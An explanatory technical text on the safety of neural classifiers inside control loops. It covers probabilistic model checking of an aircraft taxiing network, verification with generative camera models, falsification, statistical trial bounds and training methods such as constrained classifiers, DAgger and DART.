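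The method makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the error rates depend only on the true class, so the classifier recognises a pedestrian as well from 50 cells away as from two. The second is that errors at different steps are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

The second assumption can make the estimate either too low or too high. If the classifier kept the same label throughout each approach, the fast car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time instead of 9%. The car needs a long run of good labels to stop, and such a run is more likely when labels persist. But in the three-state chain, two bad labels in a row cause the crash, so persistence makes failure more likely.

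### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The researchers sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings to treat the network as a classifier. On 11,108 images supplied by their industrial partner, it gave the right position 62.4% of the time and the right heading 70.0% of the time, and its heading errors were very uneven.

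| True heading | Images | Labelled "straight" | Labelled "left" | Labelled "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

One study combined a classifier's error rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. A model checker then computed the probability of each of two failures: the aircraft moving more than 8 metres from the line it was meant to follow, and the aircraft turning more than 35 degrees away from that line.

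A calculation from the published transition rules shows that the risk is much higher on the right of the line. If the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, its next move has a 3.7% chance of taking it past 35 degrees and a 20% chance of taking it further out. In the mirror-image position on the left, the chances are 0.004% and 2.8%. An aircraft that starts on the line pointing straight ahead has a 2.6% chance of one of the two failures within three moves, almost all of it on the right. The overall accuracy of 70% does not reflect this difference.

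The team also tested a *run-time guard*, which checks values inside the network and rejects images that the network is likely to misclassify. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, accuracy rose to 65.8% for position and 76% for heading, and the computed failure probabilities fell. For an aircraft on the right and pointing right, the probability fell from 3.7% to 1.8%.

If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive images are nearly alike, so the true probability of aborting could be much higher.

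Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis requires the distribution of images to be fixed and the test images to be drawn independently from it. To keep the model simple, they also treat errors in position and heading as independent. They computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of test images. This confidence analysis could not go beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours, whereas the model checker could analyse 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

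#### Bright and dark runs

Changes in lighting violate the assumption of a fixed distribution. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and computed the risk over two stretches of 20 steps.

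| Lighting over 40 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

These figures are for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead, with the worst possible distribution over its other starting states.

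The last row comes from pooling all the images in one confusion matrix, which treats the lighting as if it changed at random from one step to the next. The pooled estimate is ten times the risk of a bright run and just over half the risk of a dark one, so it is a poor estimate of either.

If nobody knows in advance how the lighting will change, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's state that still holds after every stretch without a failure, whatever the lighting. If the risk of failure during any one stretch is at most ε, the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1%, the risk over 20 stretches is at most about 18%. Errors within each stretch must still be independent, so dividing the data by lighting does not remove the effect of a persistent shadow or a dirty lens.

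They also analysed a model of a small racing car with a laser scanner. Its worst-case failure probability was 33.8% over four left-hand bends but 6.9% over four right-hand ones. An engineer might therefore accept the car for a clockwise track but not for an anticlockwise one.

### Verification with a model of the camera

Formal verification analyses the actual network and tries to prove that the plant is safe for every image in some set. The proof covers even a run in which the worst image appears at every step, so the errors need not be independent.

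The property to prove concerns the whole loop. For example, for a system that tells an aircraft to climb or descend when another comes near, the property in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) is that the two aircraft do not collide.

Defining the set of images is harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established mathematical way to model the wide range of images a system might meet in the real world. Researchers therefore often replace the camera with a generative model, a network that produces images.

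Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing along a simulated runway.

1. They trained a generator on 10,000 simulated images. It produces an image from the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that stand for other variation, such as the visibility of the centre line's dashes.
2. They connected it to the control network. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering command, instead of working from an image of 128 pixels.
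3. They divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each.
4. They used these limits to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this over time.

When the aircraft started anywhere across the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the set of reachable states shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing, leaving an invariant set near the centre line. The analysis was inconclusive for some cases where the aircraft started near the edge pointing outwards and probably had no time to turn back.

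The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce. Its training images came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers excluded extreme values of the two extra numbers because they often produced flawed images. They also measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. This check reveals kinds of training image that the generator misses, but not conditions absent from the training data. The control network is a regressor rather than a classifier, but the same approach can determine which labels a classifier may give within a cell.

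#### Emergency braking in 2026

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. One network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and a second uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the brakes. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first searched for a failing run and, if they found none, tried to prove that every run was safe.

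| Camera model and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failing run | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the undecided cells in the last row are ones that they had not yet analysed.

Perception errors can explain only a small part of the 35% of cells with failing runs, because from nearly a third of the grid even full braking cannot stop the car in time. With the benchmark's constants, full braking decelerates the car at about 7.9 m/s², so the car needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s.

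For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used a new kind of camera model in which images at the same state differ only in physical conditions, such as lighting. An engineer can therefore tell which range of conditions a proof covers. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, the model scored 0.823 on held-out frames, compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour generator.

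More accurate networks can be harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe for a small convolutional network with an average distance error of 38 centimetres. It proved only ten cells safe for a much larger network of another type with an error of 17 centimetres. The colour results in the table are for a convolutional network, not for the network originally released with this benchmark.

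All the images were simulated, and no formal guarantee relates the camera model to a real camera. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also combines a generative model with an analysis of reachable states, and adds experiments with a physical lane-following vehicle. These experiments provide evidence about the real camera, which a proof about generated images cannot provide.

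### Searching for a failing run

Finding one failing run usually takes much less work than proving that none exists. Engineers call the search for such a run *falsification*. In the braking study, choosing starts and lighting conditions at random was enough to find most of the failing runs.

In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles*, Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019) combined random sampling with a more directed search for failures in simulated cars and quadrotors.

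1. Simulate a run from a random start.
2. If it stays safe, find the moment when it came closest to the edge of the safe set.
3. Calculate which change to the start would have moved the vehicle towards that edge.
4. Change the start accordingly and simulate again.

They report that this search can find violations even when many random samples do not. The search ends when it finds a failure or uses up its computing budget. If the budget runs out first, the controller may still be unsafe.

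The search assumes that trajectories vary smoothly with the starting state. This was reasonable for Clavière and colleagues, whose networks read the state directly and output a continuous command. When a classifier chooses among fixed commands, a tiny change in the starting state can change a label and send the plant along a very different trajectory.

The made-up plant x(next) = 1.2x − b shows how a search can miss such a failure. Suppose the classifier is wrong only within a patch 0.001 wide at x = 3.5. About 0.06% of starts between −5 and 5 eventually land in the patch, and the state then diverges. A random search of 1,000 starts would find none of these starts more than half the time. The directed search would do little better, because a run that jumps over the patch gives no information about where the patch is.

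Falsification also does not give a failure rate, because a deliberate search for bad conditions does not measure how often those conditions occur in normal use.

### Counting failures in trials

Running the complete machine many times gives a failure rate without any model of its perception. If the true probability of failure is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

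p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 in the 95% upper limit of 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A hundred flights without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 3%. It takes 300 crash-free flights to show that the rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below about 0.1%. With one crash in n flights, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The same formula applies to the zeros in a confusion matrix. TaxiNet labelled none of the 629 images from the far right of the taxiway as left of the line, but the true rate of this error could still be almost 0.5%. Păsăreanu's team left such unobserved transitions out of most of their confidence calculations to keep the calculations manageable.

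The flights must be independent of each other and take place under the conditions expected in use, but the labels within a flight need not be independent. The same is true for PAC-Bayes bounds, but this formula also requires the engineer to fix the controller beforehand. After any change to the classifier, the count must restart unless the engineer can show that the change is harmless.

Comparing two classifiers takes even more flights. An engineer needs about 2,300 flights with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between crash rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. A simulator makes that many flights practical, but it would miss a fault like the one in the Swiss drone's camera unless it reproduced that camera's images.

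Error rates are attractive because rare crashes take so long to observe. If both error rates in the three-state chain are 0.1%, the mean time to a crash is about a million steps, or nine hours at 30 labels a second. Observing 100 crashes would take more than 900 hours of flight, while observing 100 errors in each state would take about 200,000 labelled images. But if a second error follows the first with probability 0.5, the drone crashes after about 67 seconds on average instead of nine hours. This would show up in a few test flights but not in the labelled images.

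## Training a classifier for the loop it will run in

An engineer who finds persistent errors in a few test flights still has to train a better classifier. More images of the usual kind may not help, because training on such images already produced a good test score. Some control theorists add closed-loop requirements to the training problem to rule out classifiers that would violate them. Many roboticists keep ordinary training but change the data to include states that the classifier's own mistakes lead to.

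### Stability as a training constraint

In their 2019 paper, Poonawala and colleagues train a classifier by solving

minimise l_data(w) + l_control(w), with w in W.

Here w is the list of the classifier's weights, l_data penalises wrong labels, and l_control can penalise poor control. The set W contains only weights for which the loop provably behaves as required. The drone example leaves out the control term and relies on W.

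Their data loss is that of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. It gives a measurement y the score s = w₁ᵀy + w₀ and chooses between two commands by the sign of s. With the correct command coded as b = +1 or −1, the loss is

‖w‖ + 100 Σ max(0, 1 − bs).

An example adds nothing to the sum if its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

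To define W, the engineer must know where the classifier's border lies in the plane of headings and offsets. Poonawala and colleagues fitted an approximate map from states to measurements, then replaced it with a linear map, y ≈ Hx + h, near the intended equilibrium. Substituting this into the border's equation, w₁ᵀy + w₀ = 0, gives a straight line in the plane whose coefficients depend linearly on w.

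Stability near the equilibrium follows from a *polyhedral Lyapunov function* V. Wedges that meet at the equilibrium divide the plane (16 in the drone example), and V is a linear function pᵢᵀx in each wedge, so its contours are polygons. The constraints require V to be positive away from the equilibrium, continuous across wedge boundaries, and decreasing along every motion that the differential inclusion allows.

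V must fall at infinitely many states, but a result from linear algebra reduces this condition to finding a few non-negative numbers, called multipliers. The constraints multiply these unknowns by the border's coefficients, which are also unknown, so the full problem is not convex and a solver may miss the best solution. The problem becomes convex when either the multipliers or the coefficients are fixed, and the training algorithm uses this.

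1. Take a gradient step that lowers the data loss. The new weights may lie outside W.
2. Hold the weights fixed and solve for V and the multipliers.
3. Hold the multipliers fixed and solve for V and new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights hardly change, then return to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are meant to project the weights back onto W. There may be no weights that satisfy every constraint, so the algorithm allows violations and minimises their total size plus 0.001 times the distance the weights move. It therefore always returns an answer, but the stability proof holds only if every violation is zero.

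#### The test with wrong labels

Poonawala and colleagues trained two classifiers on their deliberately mislabelled data, one on the data loss alone and the other with constraints. The simulated quadrotor's scanner returned 420 readings, and the training states had headings of −30, 0 or 30 degrees and offsets of −0.5, 0 or 0.5 metres. The constraints required the border between "forward" and "turn right" to create a stable switched equilibrium beside the centre line in a bend, with the drone pointing along the path. They required the same of the border between "forward" and "turn left" for a bend in the other direction.

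Both classifiers were trained on the same wrong labels. The unconstrained one crashed the drone or left it turning on the spot, but with the constrained one, the drone settled among the intended equilibria.

This experiment tests protection against bad labels, but not the case where a highly accurate classifier controls badly. The unconstrained classifier's training data contained no "forward" labels for a drone on the path, so a held-out test with correct labels would probably have exposed its errors.

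### Designing the border before training the classifier

The canyon study by Poonawala and colleagues no longer needs the fitted map from states to measurements. It has two steps.

1. Place straight borders in the plane of headings and offsets so that they separate the labelled states and make a chosen set invariant. Among the borders that do both, prefer those with the smallest weights, which leave the widest gap.
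2. Take measurements recorded in known states, label each one according to these borders, and train a classifier on the result.

The classifier in the second step can be of any kind, including a deep network, whereas the 2019 method works only with linear ones.

One of the invariance constraints is simple enough to work out by hand. On the left edge of the safe set, half a metre from the centre line, only "forward" changes the offset, at a rate of about 0.5ψ. Suppose the classifier switches from "forward" to "turn right" at ψ = θ − kd. On the edge it then outputs "forward" only when θ − 0.5k − ψ ≥ 0, and at all those headings 0.5ψ must not be positive. By the result about multipliers, this is true exactly when some v ≥ 0 satisfies

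0.5 − v = 0 and (θ − 0.5k)v ≤ 0.

So v is 0.5, and the condition is k ≥ 2θ. With θ at 15 degrees, the border must lean by at least 30 degrees of heading per metre of offset, so an upright border (k = 0) does not meet the condition.

The same calculation shows that an invariant set may guarantee little clearance. The band around the border raises the minimum lean to 31.5 degrees per metre, and the preference for small weights selects exactly this minimum. In a long bend, the drone would then settle where the border reaches heading zero, 48 centimetres from the centre line and only 2 centimetres inside the safe set. These figures follow from the study's constants, but the study does not report where its borders ended up. An engineer who wants more clearance has to specify a narrower set. A limit of 30 centimetres, for example, would raise the minimum lean to 52.5 degrees per metre.

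#### The canyon data and result

The simulated canyon was 5 metres deep and widened to 5 metres at the top, and the scanner had a field of view of about 115 degrees. For the second step, Poonawala and colleagues drew the states for their 180 scans uniformly from a square measuring one radian by one metre. If the square was centred on the path, the scans covered headings up to 29 degrees on either side, while the safe set extends to 90 degrees. They then trained a support vector machine on the labelled scans.

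In the simulated flights, the drone drifted out of the safe set only when the classifier's borders had been fitted to the labels alone. The labels were correct this time and both sets of borders reproduced them, so this comparison shows a failure despite a perfect fit, though with only one trajectory per classifier.

The method has three acknowledged limits. The engineer must know how the state moves under each label. This is a reasonable requirement for fixed commands but harder to meet if the action also depends on the image. The alternating search is a heuristic and may not converge. The amount of computation can rise steeply with the number of state variables, because the constraints apply to each region of the state space separately. If each variable needed eight intervals, two variables would give 64 regions and six would give 262,144. The quadrotor has only two variables in this analysis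 because lower-level controllers handle its tilt and rotor speeds.

*Robust Inference and Verification of Temporal Logic Classifier-in-the-loop Systems* (Xu, 2020) proposes a related method for machines with known linear dynamics and a finite set of commands. The classifier consists of logical formulas about the recent past, learned from human demonstrations. For example, it may select the command to accelerate if the light is green and the car in front has been moving away for two seconds. The formulas must still lead to acceptable behaviour when the starting state and the surroundings differ from a demonstration within set limits, and training tries to make these limits as wide as possible. The guarantee therefore covers unmodelled movement in the surroundings, but only within these limits.

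### Labels for the states the classifier reaches

Many machines have no usable model of this kind, but a person or a slow planning program can still control them. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method by Ross and colleagues, uses such an expert to train the classifier.

1. Record the expert controlling the machine, and train a classifier on the recording.
2. Let this classifier control the machine, and record the states it reaches.
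3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new classifier on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the classifier that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert may take some of the actions in step 2. This prevents a poor first classifier from filling the data with states that a better one would never visit.

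#### The guarantee

The proof treats the rounds as a sequence of tests. In each round, a classifier's loss is its error on the states it has just steered the machine into.

1. Each new classifier is the one that fits all earlier rounds best. For losses that are strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), this way of choosing has *no regret*. Over many rounds, the average loss comes as close as desired to e_N, the average loss of the best single classifier chosen in hindsight.
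2. At least one classifier in the sequence does no worse than the average. Its error on the states that it reaches itself is therefore at most about e_N.
3. The earlier bound for errors on a policy's own states then applies. The extra cost over T steps is at most uTe_N plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

With T = 100, u = 2 and e_N = 1%, the first term is 2, whereas the T²e bound for training only on the expert's states would be 100.

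The theorem requires on the order of uT rounds if every round contains unlimited flights, and u²T² if each contains only a few. For a minute of flight with 1,800 labels and u = 5, these are about 9,000 and 81 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The experiments used 20. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the result depends on how low a loss the learner can achieve at the states it visits. If no classifier of the chosen type can match the expert there, e_N stays high no matter how many rounds are run.

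A classifier trained with DAgger also learns any flaw in the expert's rule. Suppose the expert for the canyon drone labels scans by heading alone. Off-centre scans are then labelled using the same heading thresholds as centred ones, and the drone still slides out in a bend.

#### Results and the cost in labels

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, a racing game, an expert supplied steering angles to train a linear controller that ran five times a second. Training on more laps driven by the expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly identical. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. Those rounds took about 15,000 labels, at about 1,000 a lap, or 50 minutes of driving.

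The other game was Super Mario Bros., where four linear classifiers each decided whether to press one button. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its data contained no examples of standing right next to one, and a controller trained on this data often got stuck there. DAgger collected such examples, and the controller trained on them learned to get free. Mario then covered an average of about 3,000 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The planning program supplied 100,000 labels over the 20 rounds, which a person could hardly do.

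The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the classifier reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous answer as part of the next input. Accuracy was 83.6% after training with the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. A classifier that ignored the previous letter reached 82%. Only a small part of each input depended on earlier outputs, so an error had little effect on later predictions.

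DAgger produces more labels as well as different ones, and either could explain its success. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates these two explanations for a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. The table gives success rates over 511 test scenes.

| Number of labels | All on states the expert reached | Including states the learner reached |
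|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% |

In the first row, all the labels in the last column are for the learner's states. In the second row, they are the labels DAgger had after three rounds, including the original expert data. Quadrupling the labels on the expert's states raised success by 12 points, while the same number of labels on different states raised it by 21. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round. The later rounds added about two points each, which could be due to chance.

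Several variants use fewer labels. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help when several copies of its policy disagree or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task, and HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over when necessary. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the learner finish each run, then queries the expert only about states far from earlier data. A calibration procedure sets the distance threshold. This saves effort on familiar states, but it would miss consistent errors there, such as those the made-up plant's classifier B made in the middle of its range.

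### Noise during the demonstrations

With DAgger, a partly trained classifier has to control the machine, which may be dangerous. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the expert in control but adds random disturbances to the expert's commands. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recording includes examples of recovery. The labels are the commands the expert intended, not the disturbed ones.

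The disturbances should resemble the trained policy's mistakes, but nobody knows these until after training. Laskey and colleagues therefore record a few demonstrations, train a provisional policy, measure how it differs from the expert, and set the noise for the next demonstrations accordingly. For a classifier with K commands, the machine replaces the expert's command with probability ε, choosing at random from the other K − 1. The best ε is the rate at which the provisional classifier disagrees with the expert, so if a drone classifier has 85% accuracy, the drone should carry out a wrong command in 15% of cases during the next demonstrations. The engineer can also increase the noise if the final policy is likely to do worse in operation than on the demonstrations.

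Random noise reproduces isolated mistakes much better than persistent ones. At a rate of 15%, the probability of ten wrong commands in a row is about 6 in a billion, but a real classifier could make that many whenever the sun shines into its camera. The demonstrations would contain almost no recoveries from such a run.

The method's theoretical guarantee is also weak for classifiers. Laskey and colleagues show that the expected number of wrong labels in operation differs from the expected number on the noisy demonstrations by at most T√(D/2), where T is the number of steps and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of trajectories. D is infinite without noise if the policy can depart from a deterministic expert. Adding noise makes D finite, but often still too large for the bound to be useful. For three commands, 100 steps and a disagreement rate of 1%, D is about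 6.3 and the bound is 177 wrong labels, although only 100 are possible.

The experiments, which used continuous commands, were more encouraging. In four simulated walking and running tasks, the method matched DAgger's performance. In the hardest task, which used a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's score by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger collected data by running policies that scored 80% below the expert. Four people also taught a real robot to clear a path to a bottle in a cupboard. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts when trained with noise and 49% when trained without it. Doubling the noise lowered success to 72%, perhaps because it made the robot harder for people to control.

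#### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that when commands are continuous, one round of noisy demonstrations can be enough to prevent errors from growing exponentially. The proof allows the plant to be unstable on its own, but requires the expert's loop to be incrementally stable and the plant and policies to be smooth.

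The two plants that looked identical in the demonstrations show why this works. If noise adds 0.01 to the command u₁, v moves from zero to 0.01 at the next step. The expert for plant A then adds −0.015 to its usual command, and the expert for plant B adds 0.00875, so one disturbed step is enough to tell the plants apart. More generally, noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where the loop amplifies disturbances, and the learner's own errors grow in those directions too.

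Some demonstrations must remain free of noise. In a nonlinear system, disturbed runs drift away from the path the expert would otherwise follow, and a learner trained only on disturbed runs cannot always recover that path. In the worst case, its squared error has a floor proportional to the fourth power of the noise level, however many runs it is trained on.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated queries to an expert are unnecessary in this setting. In their simulations, noise of a fixed size in every direction matched DAgger and DART on one running task and was more reliable on a humanoid. Laskey's team had found that such untuned noise worked badly, but they used a preset noise level, whereas Zhang and colleagues vary the level and mix in runs without noise. This may explain the different results.

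People may find it hard to give good demonstrations on a machine that keeps disturbing their commands. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) leaves the demonstrations clean and adds the noise afterwards. It estimates a diffusion policy's typical error from recorded data and a simulator, shifts recorded states by errors of that size, and generates short paths back to the demonstration. The method did as well as the best noise level found by trying several, without needing that search. However, no expert checks the generated paths, and the experiments took place only in simulation, with a planning program as the expert.

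### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What the engineer needs | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training (2019) | The motion under each label, and an approximate map from states to measurements | Stability near an equilibrium, for a linear classifier, if no constraint is violated |
| Border designed first | The motion under each label, and measurements taken in known states | A chosen set is invariant, if the trained classifier's borders stay within their bands |
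| DAgger | An expert who can label any state reached, and a safe way to run unfinished classifiers | Extra cost of at most uTe_N plus a constant, after enough rounds |
| DART | An expert who can keep control despite disturbances | A limit on how far the error in operation can exceed the error on demonstrations, often too loose to use |
| One round of noise | The same, with a smooth plant and an incrementally stable expert loop | No exponential error growth, for continuous commands |

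The constrained methods can correct a bad switching rule because they derive the borders from the engineer's statement of what the plant must do. They need a model of the plant, and their guarantees fail if that model is wrong. The methods that change the data need no equations of motion, but they measure success against the expert and cannot improve on the expert's rule.

An engineer could combine the two by using the designed borders as DAgger's expert. In a simulator, or with an external tracking system, the drone's state is known at every moment, so the borders can be used to label each scan automatically. The training data would then include scans from the places where the classifier takes the drone. Poonawala and colleagues did not try this, and drew their 180 states at random. These flights would still produce few scans from the edge of the safe set, because a drone with good clearance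 seldom goes there. The invariance proof depends on the labels at that edge, so the engineer would have to record those scans deliberately.
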